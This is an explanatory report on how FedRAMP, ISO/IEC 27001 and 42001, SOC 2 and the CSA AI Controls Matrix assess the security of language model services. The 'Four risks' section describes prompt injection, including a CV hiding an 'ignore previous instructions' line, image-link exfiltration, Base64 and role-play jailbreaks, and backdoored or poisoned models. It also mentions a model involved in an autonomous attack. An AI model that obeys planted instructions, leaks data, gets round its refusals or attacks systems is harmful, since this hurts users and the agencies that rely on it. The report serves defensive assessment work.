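# How cloud security certification schemes assess the risks of large language models

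## What a cloud security certificate says and what a language model changes

A cloud service is software or computing capacity that a provider runs on its own or rented machines and that customers use over the internet. Customers rarely get to inspect those machines, so governments and industry bodies run certification schemes, which set security requirements for cloud services and record which services meet them. The best known include FedRAMP (the US government's Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program), Germany's C5, Australia's IRAP, and SOC 2 and CSA STAR, which companies use worldwide. Most of these schemes predate cloud services built on large language models. A large language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to continue a passage piece by piece. Such models now answer questions, summarise files and operate other software.

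A certificate supports only the claim that a described set of components met a described set of requirements on a certain date or over a certain period, so it does not mean that nobody can break in.

### Who does what

The provider builds the service, operates it and assembles the evidence for certification. An assessor, normally an independent firm, examines that evidence and tests the service. The body that runs the scheme writes the rules and decides whether the service meets them. The customer reads the results and decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

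The definitions that FedRAMP (2026) issued with its new rules in June follow this division closely. The evidence forms a "certification package", which US law describes as the essential information an agency can use to decide whether to authorize a system. FedRAMP certifies the service, and each agency then grants or withholds its own authorization to operate. Until 2026 FedRAMP called its own decision an "authorization" too, which makes older documents easy to misread.

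The provider hires the assessor, which is an obvious weak point. Some firms also sell advice to one provider while assessing another. This caused confusion, which is partly why FedRAMP dropped the term "Third-Party Assessment Organization" for assessors. FedRAMP's safeguard is that it remains the final assessor.

Buyers tend to call all of these documents certificates, but they support different conclusions. A service certification, such as FedRAMP's, covers one packaged product inside a stated boundary. A management system certification, usually to ISO/IEC 27001, covers how an organisation runs its security: whether it identifies risks, gives them owners, audits itself and corrects what it finds. A company can add a chatbot to its product a week after receiving an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and keep the certificate, even though no auditor has looked at the chatbot.

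An attestation is an auditor's signed opinion on what the provider's management has stated about its service. SOC 2 and C5 reports both take this form. The customer has to read the description of the system, the auditor's tests and any exceptions the auditor found, because the auditor doesn't award a pass.

In accreditation, an outside body checks that an assessing firm is competent and independent enough to do the work. FedRAMP gives a comparable status, "FedRAMP Recognized", to firms that may assess on its behalf. Neither status is evidence about any particular cloud service or shows by itself that the firm's testers have ever attacked a language model.

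### How an assessor checks a control

A control is a required safeguard, such as limiting access or logging events. FedRAMP's older route to certification is based on SP 800-53, a catalogue of controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One of these controls, SC-28, deals with information "at rest", meaning information in storage. FedRAMP's version, reproduced in Cloudaware's *SC-28 Protection of Information at Rest (L)(M)(H)*, requires the provider to protect the confidentiality and integrity of that information. An addition to the control, reproduced in STIGViewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, calls for cryptography to prevent unauthorized disclosure and modification. NIST's explanation, in CSF Tools' *SC-28*, extends the control beyond customer files to system information such as firewall rules and the data used to authenticate users.

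NIST's archived *assessment cases overview* lists three ways for an assessor to gather evidence: examine, interview and test. Suppose a provider keeps its customers' files in a rented storage service. The assessor first examines the security plan, the encryption policy and the exported settings of each storage area. The assessor then interviews the administrator about who holds the encryption keys and what happens to backups. To test the service, the assessor creates a new storage area to see whether encryption is on by default, then tries to read a backup from an account that lacks the key.

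Each method can expose problems that another missed. For example, the plan may say that all data is encrypted, but the administrator may remember an old export folder, and a test may then show that anyone with a staff account can read it. FedRAMP's guidance, in Cloudaware's copy, covers this sort of gap. It notes that many infrastructure services leave encryption for the customer to switch on, and it requires the provider to verify the setting.

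NIST (2022) describes the purpose of such procedures as verifying that controls are in place, meet their objectives and achieve the desired results. FedRAMP divides this into verification, which confirms that the provider has implemented a required practice, and validation, which confirms that the measure supports the expected security outcome. For encrypted storage, verifying the control nearly validates it, because if encryption is on and the keys are safe, a thief who copies the disk can't read the data. But an assessor can quickly verify that a filter meant to keep hostile text away from a language model is running and still know very little about whether it works.

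NIST wrote its catalogue of controls for information systems in general. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) is a NIST project to adapt the catalogue through overlays, which are documents that select and adjust controls for one kind of system. NIST circulated an outline for predictive models in January 2026, but in October it still listed language model assistants and agents as proposed use cases.

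The project's name contains "Super Intelligence" because an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order gives the new term the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026), so "SI" and "AI" cover the same systems, and agencies still use both.

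### The parts of a language model service

Readers need to know what the service consists of to see where a classic control stops applying. The table uses the vocabulary of NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025, AI 100-2 E2025), which classifies attacks on such systems. The last column matters most for security because it shows whose text or code the service trusts.

| Part | What it is | Who usually supplies it |
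|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it responds | The model's developer, often a different company from the cloud provider |
| Prompt | The text of a request to the model | The user, or software acting for the user |
| System instructions | Standing directions that come before the user's text, also called the system prompt | The designer of the application |
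| Context | Everything the model takes in before it produces one response | The application, which assembles it afresh each time |
| Retrieved documents | Passages that the application looks up and adds to the context | Anyone who can write to the database, mailbox or website it searches |
| Tools | Functions that software runs at the model's request, such as a web search or sending an email | The provider, the customer or a third party |
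| Output | The text the model produces, for a person to read or for software to act on | The model |

NIST illustrates the assembly with a financial assistant that its designer has instructed to be helpful and concise. A user has asked for a company's net income, received an answer, and now asks for the operating cash flow. The application finds two documents about the company's results and gives them to the model in a single context with the instructions, the earlier exchange and the new question. Looking up material for the model before it responds is called retrieval-augmented generation. In an agent, the model selects an action, software carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the cycle repeats until the task is done.

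Encrypted storage protects the model's weights, saved conversations and the document database while they are on disk. But to produce an answer, the application has to decrypt the relevant documents and copy them into the model's context. Encryption then has no effect on what the model repeats or to whom, so a confidential document can leave the service in an answer even when the encryption has worked as intended.

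### Four risks

NIST classifies attacks on generative models by the attacker's aim: making the service unavailable, corrupting its results, obtaining private information, or bypassing the owner's restrictions on its use. It leaves attacks on the underlying platform, which cloud certification already covers well, to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. An assessment of the model itself must cover four further risks, which do not match NIST's categories one to one.

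Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. NIST defines it as exploiting the way untrusted input is joined to a prompt written by a more trusted party. The attack is direct when the attacker is the user, and indirect when the text is in content that the model reads for someone else. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example of an indirect attack. A recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and one candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The candidate has no access to the recruiter's system, and the recruiter sees only a good score. NIST notes that the victim of an indirect attack is often the person using the model.

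Output exfiltration is the loss of confidential data through what a model writes, links to or sends. NIST has no class called output exfiltration and treats such cases as privacy compromise. For example, an employee may ask an assistant to summarise a web page that contains hostile instructions. These tell the model to end its answer with an image whose web address contains the employee's earlier messages. When the browser fetches the image, it sends those messages to the attacker's server. NIST lists image display among the features that attackers may exploit in this way. Even without an outside attacker, a tool that should only summarise a database may reproduce whole rows if a user asks for them. With certain models and datasets, researchers recovered more than 60% of hidden prompts using a small, fixed set of queries.

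A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its provider has trained or configured it to refuse. If a model refuses a request for malicious code, the user might encode the request in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. The model may be able to decode the text even though its safety training never covered requests in that form. Other jailbreaks ask the model to play a character who has no rules. The user is the attacker, and the harm may fall on people with no connection to the service. Traditional security analysis covers confidentiality, integrity and availability, and a successful jailbreak can leave all three intact. NIST added misuse as a separate category for generative systems, and an assessor who works only from the traditional three could conclude that a jailbreak is not a finding. Jailbreaks and injection overlap in practice, since attackers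 can also plant jailbreak techniques in documents that a model will read.

Model provenance is evidence of who made a model, from what data and code, and whether anyone altered it. When that evidence is thin, a provider may be hosting a model with a backdoor, a hidden fault that certain inputs trigger. For example, a team might download a free coding model that performs well in every trial but writes insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in the request. Backdoors can enter through the training data. Some dataset publishers supply lists of web addresses rather than the content, and an attacker can buy a lapsed address and put new material there. Researchers have found that backdoors can survive both later fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) and additional safety training. A cryptographic checksum lets the team confirm that it received the file the publisher released,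 but doesn't reveal whether that file already contained a backdoor. NIST adds that organisations may be unable to audit a model's weights as they often can open-source code.

### Two assumptions behind the classic controls

Much of application security depends on keeping instructions separate from data. The standard example is SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and a poorly written program runs them. Parameterised queries reliably prevent this by passing the user's entry to the database separately from the command, so that the database never treats the entry as a command. An assessor can read the code, confirm that every query is parameterised, and consider the problem solved.

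A language model offers no such separation. NIST compares the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, since in both cases data and instructions share a channel. David C considers the comparison dangerous because it leads security staff to expect an equally strong remedy. A database engine processes commands and stored values differently, whereas a model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from everything before it. Developers can mark some passages as data or train the model to prioritize its designer's instructions, and both measures make attacks less likely to succeed. David C thinks that prompt injection may never be fully preventable and that whoever owns the risk has to manage what is left.

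The two sources agree on the practical consequence, which is that classic controls still have a large role. NIST suggests designing the system on the assumption that the model will produce malicious output if malicious people can reach it. David C wants ordinary, non-model safeguards to limit what the system can do, and endorses the rule that a model handling text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. An assistant would then have no access to powerful tools while it reads email from strangers. An assessor can check such a restriction through documents, interviews and tests, much as they would check encryption.

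Certification also assumes that a component that passes a test will keep behaving the same way until somebody changes it. FedRAMP calls unwanted change "drift", a departure from the assessed state through altered settings, software or privileges, and monitoring tools are good at detecting it. A model's behaviour can shift without any such alteration. Many services choose each token partly at random, so an attack that fails nine times may succeed on the tenth. New material enters the document store every day, and NIST cites research in which a single crafted document steered a system's answers. Outsiders also keep inventing attacks. NIST therefore describes evaluations as measurements of a model's vulnerability at one moment, and warns that they may underestimate what an attacker with more time, resources or luck could find.

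Conventional software can also become vulnerable without being changed, when someone discovers a flaw in it, and schemes have long handled this with scanning, patches and deadlines. A patch usually removes the flaw, and the assessor can confirm this. But after a provider blocks one wording of a prompt injection, others remain, and David C warns against filtering for known phrases because attackers have endless ways to rephrase. The assessor can instead report an attack success rate, the share of test attacks that achieved their goal, for one set of attacks on one version of the service. The customer has to decide whether that rate is tolerable for their intended use, and David C advises that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

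## What FedRAMP requires of a language model service

FedRAMP has no separate certification for language models, so a chatbot goes through the same process as a payroll system. That process follows the Consolidated Rules for 2026, which FedRAMP released in June. According to *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the rules already govern new applications through the programme's newer route and take full effect for other certifications on 1 January 2027.

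### Two routes and four classes

FedRAMP's older route, Rev5, is named after the fifth revision of SP 800-53, the NIST catalogue of security controls. It requires a provider to explain how its service meets each control on a fixed list. The newer route, 20x, was introduced in 2025 and assesses a service against Key Security Indicators, short statements of security outcomes. FedRAMP prefers 20x and will stop accepting new Rev5 applications on 11 June 2027. It plans to end existing Rev5 certifications on 31 December 2028, according to *Time for a Change* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. After that, the Rev5 controls will no longer cover what the indicators leave out.

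Four classes, A to D, replace FedRAMP's old Low, Moderate and High levels. In its certification ruleset, FedRAMP (2026) sets the following requirements for these classes.

| Class | Old level | Fresh independent assessment | Automated checks of each indicator under 20x |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None (new entry class) | Optional | Optional |
| B | Low | Required | At least one, recommended |
| C | Moderate | Required | At least two, required |
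| D | High | Required | At least four, required |

"Fresh" means that a FedRAMP Recognized assessor finished the work within the previous three months. The automated checks are typically scripts that repeatedly confirm that a safeguard is in place. A higher class requires more checks, but they can examine the same thing. For example, two checks on outbound traffic might both read firewall settings, and neither would have to involve the model.

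Class A relies largely on work done for other schemes. The provider needs a SOC 2 Type II report, an earlier Rev5 assessment or a certification from GovRAMP (a similar programme for state and local government), completed within the past twelve months. It must also address seven of the indicators, which cover change logging, network traffic, staff training, account management, passwordless login, incident response procedures and the protection of information. FedRAMP wants a proper summary for each, and remarks that "just saying 'see SOC 2 report' is not particularly helpful". A chatbot can reach Class A without submitting evidence on least privilege, the authentication of software accounts, supply chain risk or the integrity of components, which are among the indicators that matter most for a language model.

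The larger change is in the evidence FedRAMP accepts. In Rev5 packages, providers mainly wrote narratives describing their safeguards control by control. Anecdotes, a company that sells compliance software, gives backups as an example. A provider describes its backup and contingency planning under Rev5, but under 20x it has to supply machine-readable evidence that its backups match its recovery objectives and that it keeps testing its ability to recover. Crowell & Moring add that FedRAMP now largely expects providers to define and justify their own security methods.

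Requiring proof, as 20x does, is partly an improvement for language model services. A provider could once have described its prompt filters persuasively, and agency readers would have had little way to judge the description. But 20x requires proof only of the outcomes it lists, so the choice of outcomes matters a great deal.

### The indicators that bear on a language model

FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) contains 46 indicators in ten groups. All 46 apply at Class C, and five are optional at Class B. None mentions AI, language models or prompts. The word "model" appears only in "authorization model", which means a way of deciding who may access what.

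FedRAMP tells providers that they "should" apply every indicator to every part of the service inside the assessment scope, including the model. "Should" is weaker than "must", but it gives an assessor a reason to ask about the model. For example, several indicators apply to an assistant that reads an employee's email, searches the department's files and can send replies, and each covers part of the risk.

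The least privilege indicator requires that "each user or device can only access the resources they need". A companion indicator extends the principle to "all user and non-user accounts and services", so it also covers the account used by the software that carries out a language model assistant's requests. The assessor can check what that account is allowed to do. If it can open every mailbox in the department in order to serve one employee, the provider has a clear failing to correct. If it can open only that employee's mail and send only from that employee's address, the assessor would normally be satisfied. However, a hostile email could still cause the assistant to forward confidential messages using only the permissions it properly holds.

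David C's rule on privileges would close this gap, because the assistant would have to lose some permissions whenever it opened a stranger's email. The companion indicator also calls for "just-in-time" authorization, which gives an account a permission only when it needs it. An assessor could reasonably ask whether the assistant's permission to send mail works this way and is withdrawn while it reads untrusted text. The provider could reasonably reply that the indicator was written with administrators' accounts in mind.

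Non-user authentication concerns how one piece of software proves its identity to another. When the assistant asks the mail server to send a message, the server should be able to verify that the request came from the assistant. This protects against stolen credentials but not against prompt injection, because after a successful injection the request still comes from the assistant.

Another indicator requires providers to keep reviewing whether their systems "limit inbound and outbound network traffic". This is the closest item on the list to a control on output exfiltration. If the assistant has a tool that fetches web pages, the provider can restrict it to approved addresses, and the assessor can test the restriction by asking the assistant to fetch a forbidden one. But in the image attack described earlier, the employee's browser sends the data out from the agency's computer, so the traffic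 never passes through the provider's firewall. A provider with excellent outbound filtering could still be exposed unless it also controls which links and images the assistant may display.

FedRAMP lets the provider decide which resources and event types to log. The provider keeps a list of them and reviews it to make sure that the logging happens. For an ordinary application, the list would include logins, settings changes and file access. An investigator reconstructing a prompt injection would also need the documents the application retrieved, the tool requests the model produced and the text it returned. An assessor can ask whether those are on the list, but the indicator doesn't require them. Such logs also create a risk, because they hold copies of whatever employees typed. The indicator on restricting access to log data is one of the five that are optional at Class B.

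Two indicators cover the supply chain. The first requires providers to identify, review and mitigate "potential supply chain risks". The second requires them to automatically monitor third-party software for "upstream vulnerabilities", meaning flaws in components from other suppliers. This monitoring works well for a software library, where a researcher reports a flaw, a public database lists it and the provider's scanner finds the affected version. It is much less likely to find a backdoor in a model's weights, because the backdoor may not have been discovered. The first indicator is more useful for this risk, because an assessor can read it to include the origin of the weights and the training data.

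The integrity indicator requires providers to "use cryptographic methods" to check their components. For a model, this means comparing a checksum or verifying a signature before loading the weights. The check would detect a file swapped in storage, but not a backdoor already in the publisher's version.

A few other indicators could be interpreted broadly enough to cover risks from the model. Providers must compare the configuration of third-party resources with "the original provider's best practices and guidance", so if a model's developer has published advice on handling untrusted text, the assessor can ask whether the service follows it. Automated testing of changes during deployment could include tests of the model. Providers must also review how well they are protected against "denial of service attacks and other unwanted activity". An assessor might extend that phrase to prompt injection,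 although the indicators listed near it all concern networks.

FedRAMP also links nearly all of the indicators to controls in SP 800-53, which could give assessors another reason to consider prompt injection. The indicator on minimising the attack surface is linked to SI-10, the control on validating input, and in October 2026 FedRAMP linked the network traffic indicator to it as well. NIST's discussion of SI-10 describes screening input so that an interpreter doesn't mistake content for commands, a mistake very close to prompt injection. But the checks it describes cover things like length, character set and permitted values, and an email telling the assistant to forward a file would pass all of them.

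A determined assessor can therefore find grounds for asking about most of the risks, though jailbreaks are the hardest to tie to an indicator. But if the provider has no good answer, the assessor may have no clear requirement to cite. For example, no indicator plainly requires a provider to test its own assistant for prompt injection.

### How FedRAMP has treated AI as a special case

FedRAMP has twice given AI services special treatment, and both times it changed their place in the queue and left the security requirements alone.

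FedRAMP first tried to prioritize AI services after President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. A draft of its *Emerging Technology Prioritization Framework* (2024), dated 26 January 2024, proposed moving three kinds of generative AI service towards the front of the authorization queue: chat interfaces, tools for writing and debugging code, and image generators. Up to three services of each kind could move ahead. They would still go through the ordinary authorization process, which would take about as long as for any similar product.

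According to the draft, the authorization process considers the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the data that the provider protects, and "does not certify the nature or quality of the functionality". Agencies would have to judge for themselves how well a chatbot worked. This division makes sense for most software, where a poor search function is a nuisance and not a security problem. It is harder to maintain for a language model, because an assistant that follows instructions in a stranger's email has a flaw in how it functions that can also expose the agency's confidential data.

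The draft used benchmarks, or standard tests with published scores, to evaluate AI services applying for priority. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP, dropped them from the final version, published later in 2024 after more than 200 public comments. GSA's *Making access to AI a priority* (2024) explains that applicants would instead supply model cards, documents in which a developer describes a model's intended uses and limitations. GSA also allowed up to twelve services at first and required that any use of government data for general AI training be opt-in. The change replaced measurements with developers' own descriptions, though benchmark scores would have shown agencies little about security, since a model that writes or codes well can still resist injection poorly.

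The framework didn't last long enough to show much. FedRAMP removed the framework's page on 28 January 2025, under an executive order by President Trump rescinding earlier orders, according to its record of changes (FedRAMP, 2026).

The second attempt began that August. GSA (2025) announced that FedRAMP would prioritise conversational AI services for routine use by federal workers, after an urgent request from the Chief Information Officers Council, a body of senior technology officials from across the government. FedRAMP (2025) set five criteria, all of which a service had to meet:

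1. It offers business features such as single sign-on, automatic creation and removal of accounts, role-based access control and real-time analytics.
2. It guarantees data separation and protection, and nothing a model learns from training on a customer's data leaves that customer's environment without permission.
3. At least five large federal agencies want it, or the Council specifically recommends it.
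4. Agencies can buy it through GSA's main purchasing schedule.
5. It can meet the requirements for 20x within two months of acceptance.

The first two concern security directly. Access control determines who can use the service and what they can reach, and the guarantee on training addresses the AI-specific risk that a model trained on one customer's documents might repeat them to another. The third and fourth concern demand and procurement. The fifth refers back to the ordinary 20x requirements, so it covers security but adds nothing specific to language models.

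None of the five requires anyone to test how the model behaves. The second comes closest, but it requires only a guarantee that each customer's data is kept separate from other customers' data. An assistant could show one employee's personnel file to a colleague in the same agency without breaking that guarantee.

FedRAMP gave the prioritised providers extra help before and after they submitted their packages, and it listed ChatGPT Enterprise first. Perplexity, whose search engine writes answers with a language model, was also on the list by November 2025, when GSA (2025) described it as one of only two AI services to have reached this stage.

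### Which products hold which certification

Because the 20x programme has moved quickly, there are now both pilot and full certifications, which are easy to confuse because they carry the same class letters. FedRAMP only began publicly marking the pilot ones on its Marketplace, the official list of services, on 21 October 2026. The table shows their status in early November.

| Product | Route | Class | Status |
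|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform | 20x pilot | C | Certified |
| Gemini for Government | 20x pilot | B | Certified |
| Gemini for Government | Rev5, as part of Google Cloud | D | Certified |
| Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform | 20x, full | C | Certified |
| Anthropic's 20x listing | 20x, full | Not stated | Preparing, not yet certified |
| Claude for Government | Rev5 (inferred) | D | Authorized, according to Anthropic |

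Perplexity has the first full 20x certification at Class C. An earlier version of its Marketplace entry, FedRAMP's *Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform*, listed the product at Class B with a status date of 1 February 2026. The Class C status dates from 28 October, according to EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity’s Platform as Class C Certified* (2026). Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, counted seven Class A certifications by then and nearly 100 products at the start of the process. No product had a full 20x certification at Class B, and none had any 20x certification at Class D, for which FedRAMP had only proposed a pilot.

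ChatGPT was certified under the pilot. FedRAMP lists it at Class C with a status date of 9 January 2026, and OpenAI (2026) announced the equivalent "Moderate" authorization in April. Pilot and full certificates use different lists of indicators. Anecdotes counts 56 indicators for Low and 61 for Moderate in the pilot, compared with 46 now. Two products at Class C may therefore have passed different assessments, though the counts alone don't show which list was more demanding.

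FedRAMP's *Gemini for Government* dates that service's Class B certification to 21 January 2026. Google Cloud's *FedRAMP overview* lists FedRAMP itself as the independent assessor for that certificate, and an outside firm, Coalfire Systems, as the assessor for Google Cloud's Rev5 certification. A new applicant at Class B would now need a fresh assessment from a recognised independent service.

The same Gemini product therefore holds both a Class B and a Class D certificate. Google Cloud tells agencies that the Class B certificate covers publicly releasable information of minimal sensitivity, and refers those with more sensitive data to its other deployment guidance. The class reflects the assurance behind a particular deployment, not Gemini's resistance to attack.

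Anthropic's position is the most confusing because FedRAMP and Anthropic describe different certifications. FedRAMP shows Anthropic's 20x listing in "initial implementation", with no certification yet and the class unknown, while Anthropic describes Claude for Government as authorized at FedRAMP High, the old name for Class D. Both can be true, because a product may hold a Rev5 certification while its provider prepares a 20x application. Claude for Government's High authorization must come from Rev5, since no 20x Class D certification exists. Agencies can also use Claude models through services that Amazon and Google run in their own certified environments.

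Anthropic tells customers who ask whether the models themselves are FedRAMP authorized that they are "software components, not cloud services". This fairly describes how the scheme works and explains why a model can be newer than the certificate of the service it runs in. OpenAI's announcement in April mentioned GPT-5.5. Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that by August the GPT-5.6 models had become available through the same authorized product, weeks after one of them was involved in carrying out an autonomous digital attack. FedRAMP has separate rules for changes to a certified service, but none of its indicators assesses what a new model is inclined to do.

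The certified product may also differ from the commercial one. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, stated that the government version supported only the ordinary chat mode. A narrower product is usually safer, because a chatbot without tools gives an attacker less to exploit. An agency therefore can't apply a judgement about the government version to the commercial one.

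### NIST's overlays and the Pentagon's own rules

More specific requirements could come from NIST. Since FedRAMP ties its indicators to SP 800-53, an overlay explaining how those controls apply to language models would give assessors something to cite. NIST's overlay project, which it announced in August 2025, has five use cases:

- organisations that use or adapt generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model
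- organisations that use or fine-tune predictive AI
- systems with a single AI agent
- systems in which several agents work together
- developers who build AI models

The January 2026 outline deals with the second of these. Predictive models produce a score or a category, such as the probability that a payment is fraudulent. The outline shows how NIST intends to arrange the overlay, and NIST is seeking comment on the approach, so assessors can't yet use it as a finished set of requirements. It also has limited relevance to a chatbot. The parts about poisoned training data and stolen weights would carry over, but a chatbot also faces risks from reading instructions in emails and writing links in its answers, which a fraud detector doesn't do.

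The language model overlay was still a proposal in October, and even a finished overlay wouldn't bind providers until FedRAMP or an agency adopted it.

Congress has given the Department of Defense more direct instructions. Section 1512 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026 gave it 180 days to produce a department-wide policy on the security of AI systems. The policy must address threats including prompt injection, jailbreaks, data leakage, model tampering and supply chain attacks, which together cover all four risks described earlier. Section 1513 adds a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI that the department acquires, building on existing standards such as NIST's.

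These provisions apply to the Department of Defense and don't change what FedRAMP requires of a provider selling to a civilian agency. They also let the department decide what tests, if any, a contractor must pass. But they show that a legal requirement can name the threats to a language model without prescribing the technical details.

### General outcomes or specific tests

FedRAMP deliberately chose to require general outcomes, for good reasons. Rules tied to a specific technology go out of date. If FedRAMP had fixed a set of injection prompts in 2024, developers would by now have trained their models to refuse those prompts, and a perfect score would mean very little. A general outcome also lets the provider adopt a better defence as soon as one exists. Technology-specific rules can also be slow to write. NIST's project had run for more than a year without producing a language model overlay,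 while OpenAI had brought GPT-5.5 and then GPT-5.6 into its government service within four months.

Providers also have a practical argument for a single short list. Nearly 100 products had begun the 20x process by November, and most cloud services aren't chatbots. A short list keeps the programme manageable for FedRAMP and for companies with few compliance staff. If every new technology brought its own tests, the rules could soon become as long as the documents that 20x is replacing.

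The argument for specific rules is that a named test would settle, before the assessment begins, whether the assessor has to attack the model. The provider pays the assessor, usually wants to finish quickly, and chooses how to show that it meets each indicator. Without a named test, an assessor who wants to spend a week attacking the model has to persuade this client that "least privilege" or "other unwanted activity" calls for it. Another firm, assessing a rival product, may never raise the subject. Both products then appear on the Marketplace with the same class, and an agency comparing them can't tell from the class which one an assessor tried to attack.

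FedRAMP's own list suggests that the two approaches are easier to combine than they seem. It already names particular threats and defences that FedRAMP considered important enough, such as denial of service attacks and login methods that resist phishing. Neither entry dictates a product or a script. FedRAMP could add a similar indicator requiring providers to keep testing how well the service resists instructions hidden in content that the model reads. The provider and assessor would still choose the attacks and could replace them as new ones appeared. At Class C, the provider would need at least two automated methods of checking the result.

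Under such an indicator, each agency would still have to decide how many successful attacks are too many. FedRAMP also sets no pass mark in the denial of service indicator, and a rate of successful attacks that is acceptable for an assistant that summarises public web pages would be dangerously high for one that can send email.

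## What other certification schemes require

None of FedRAMP's indicators mentions prompt injection, but many providers never go through FedRAMP. Outside the US federal government, a customer who asks about security is more likely to receive an ISO certificate, a SOC 2 report or a link to a public registry. German and Australian customers may receive a report based on a national catalogue. The buyer needs to know what the document covers, who checked it, whether a required control names any of the four risks, whether anyone had to test how the model behaves, and how long the result lasts. The buyer also needs to know which controls are mandatory, because they can be optional in a compulsory assessment and mandatory in a voluntary one.

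### ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001

A company that wants an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate chooses which part of its business the certificate will cover and decides how to treat the risks there. It then compares its decisions with a list of 93 reference controls and explains any it leaves out. An accredited firm, which ISO calls a certification body, audits all of this. The controls cover subjects such as suppliers, secure development and logging, but none mentions language models.

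ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, takes the same approach to AI. It applies to organisations that develop, supply or use AI systems. Its 38 reference controls cover impact assessments, the origin of data and the verification of AI systems, among other topics. The verification control requires an organisation to document how it will check a system and which criteria it will apply, but the organisation chooses the criteria.

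Suppose a company sells an assistant that drafts replies to customer complaints, and requires 95% of the drafts to be factually correct on a set of sample complaints. The company runs the test every month, keeps the results and has a manager sign them off. An auditor would find no fault with this process, even if nobody had ever tested the assistant with a complaint containing hostile instructions.

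If the company had listed prompt injection as a risk, the auditor would expect to see a treatment, an owner and some evidence that the treatment works. Both standards require organisations to evaluate their own performance, so the auditor could ask how the company knows that its filter stops attacks. The supplier's good reputation would be weak evidence. But the company still decides what counts as working. One company might tolerate a 2% attack success rate and another 40%, and both could conform to the standard if they had assessed the risk and a responsible manager had accepted it.

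Certifying a management system doesn't certify a model's resistance to attack, because the auditor samples decisions and records, while resistance depends on the particular model, its instructions and its tools. But the risk changes quickly, so a company that has to keep reviewing its risks may be safer after two years than one that passed a single demanding test and then stopped looking. This is true only if its reviews cover injection and jailbreaks.

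Another weakness is that auditors may know too little about AI. Someone who has spent a career checking access lists and backup logs may not think to ask where an assistant's retrieved documents come from. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds to the general rules for certification bodies. It requires them to show that their ISO/IEC 42001 auditors are competent in AI, and it governs how they plan those audits. An auditor can meet the standard without attacking a model to test its security.

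Certificates under both standards normally last three years, with a shorter surveillance audit at least once a year. The standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them compulsory.

### SOC 2

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants publishes the criteria for SOC 2 reports. The security criteria always apply, and a provider can add others on availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The criteria are broad. For example, a provider must restrict access to its systems and watch for new vulnerabilities. The Institute also supplies "points of focus", which illustrate what a provider might consider under each criterion, but a provider doesn't have to satisfy every one.

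The provider writes its own controls to meet the criteria, and the auditor tests them. In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a certain date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, often six or twelve months.

The provider's wording therefore largely determines what the auditor tests. Imagine three companies that sell similar assistants:

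- Company A writes that its application screens users' prompts with a content filter. The auditor inspects the filter's settings, confirms that it was running throughout the period and perhaps submits a prompt or two.
- Company B writes that an outside team attacks the assistant every quarter with hostile documents, and that engineers resolve serious findings within 30 days. The auditor asks for the four test reports and checks a sample of the findings against the deadline.
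- Company C writes nothing about prompts. The auditor tests its staff accounts, backups and change records.

All three could receive a clean opinion. Company B's report would be by far the most useful to a customer, but Company B has also taken the greatest risk, because the auditor will record an exception if its team skips the test for one quarter. Company C never promised to run the test, so not running it isn't an exception. A provider that wants a report without exceptions therefore has some reason to promise less.

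An auditor could object that Company C's controls don't address the main danger to its only product, because the auditor's opinion covers whether the controls are suitable for meeting the criteria. However, no criterion mentions prompt injection or requires testing the model, so the auditor, like a FedRAMP assessor, would have no clear requirement to cite.

A clean opinion in a SOC 2 report does not cover models or prompts if the report's controls and tests never mention them. SOC 2 reports have no expiry date. They describe a past date or period, and customers commonly expect a new report each year.

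### The Cloud Security Alliance's matrix and registry

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry association, has gone much further in writing controls for AI. Its AI Controls Matrix extends the Cloud Controls Matrix, the list of controls that its older STAR programme uses for cloud services. According to *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026), the current version has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, up from 243 in the version released in 2025.

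Most of these objectives aren't specific to AI. *Can GenAI Services Be Trusted?* (Catteddu, 2025) classified 37 of the 242 objectives in the draft at the time as specific to AI, 183 as relevant to both AI and cloud services, and 22 as specific to the cloud. The total has grown by only five since. A provider could therefore meet the great majority of the matrix with work it had already done for an ordinary cloud service.

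The AI-specific part addresses some of the four risks directly. Bregkou identifies AIS-15 as the control on prompt injection. The closest controls on model provenance are STA-09, which calls for a "service Bill of Materials" (an inventory of a product's components), and MDS-13, on "secure model serialization". Serialization means saving a model as a file, and it matters because some file formats allow hidden code to run when somebody loads the model. DSP-24 concerns the relevance of training data.

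MDS-13 belongs to a domain called Model Security, the only one of the 18 without a counterpart in the cloud matrix. Its 13 controls cover threats such as poisoned models, stolen weights and prompt injection. Bregkou also lists the disclosure of sensitive data among the risks that AI amplifies, but doesn't single out a control for output exfiltration or mention jailbreaks. A buyer worried about either should read the provider's answers on filtering and adversarial testing rather than rely on the size of the matrix.

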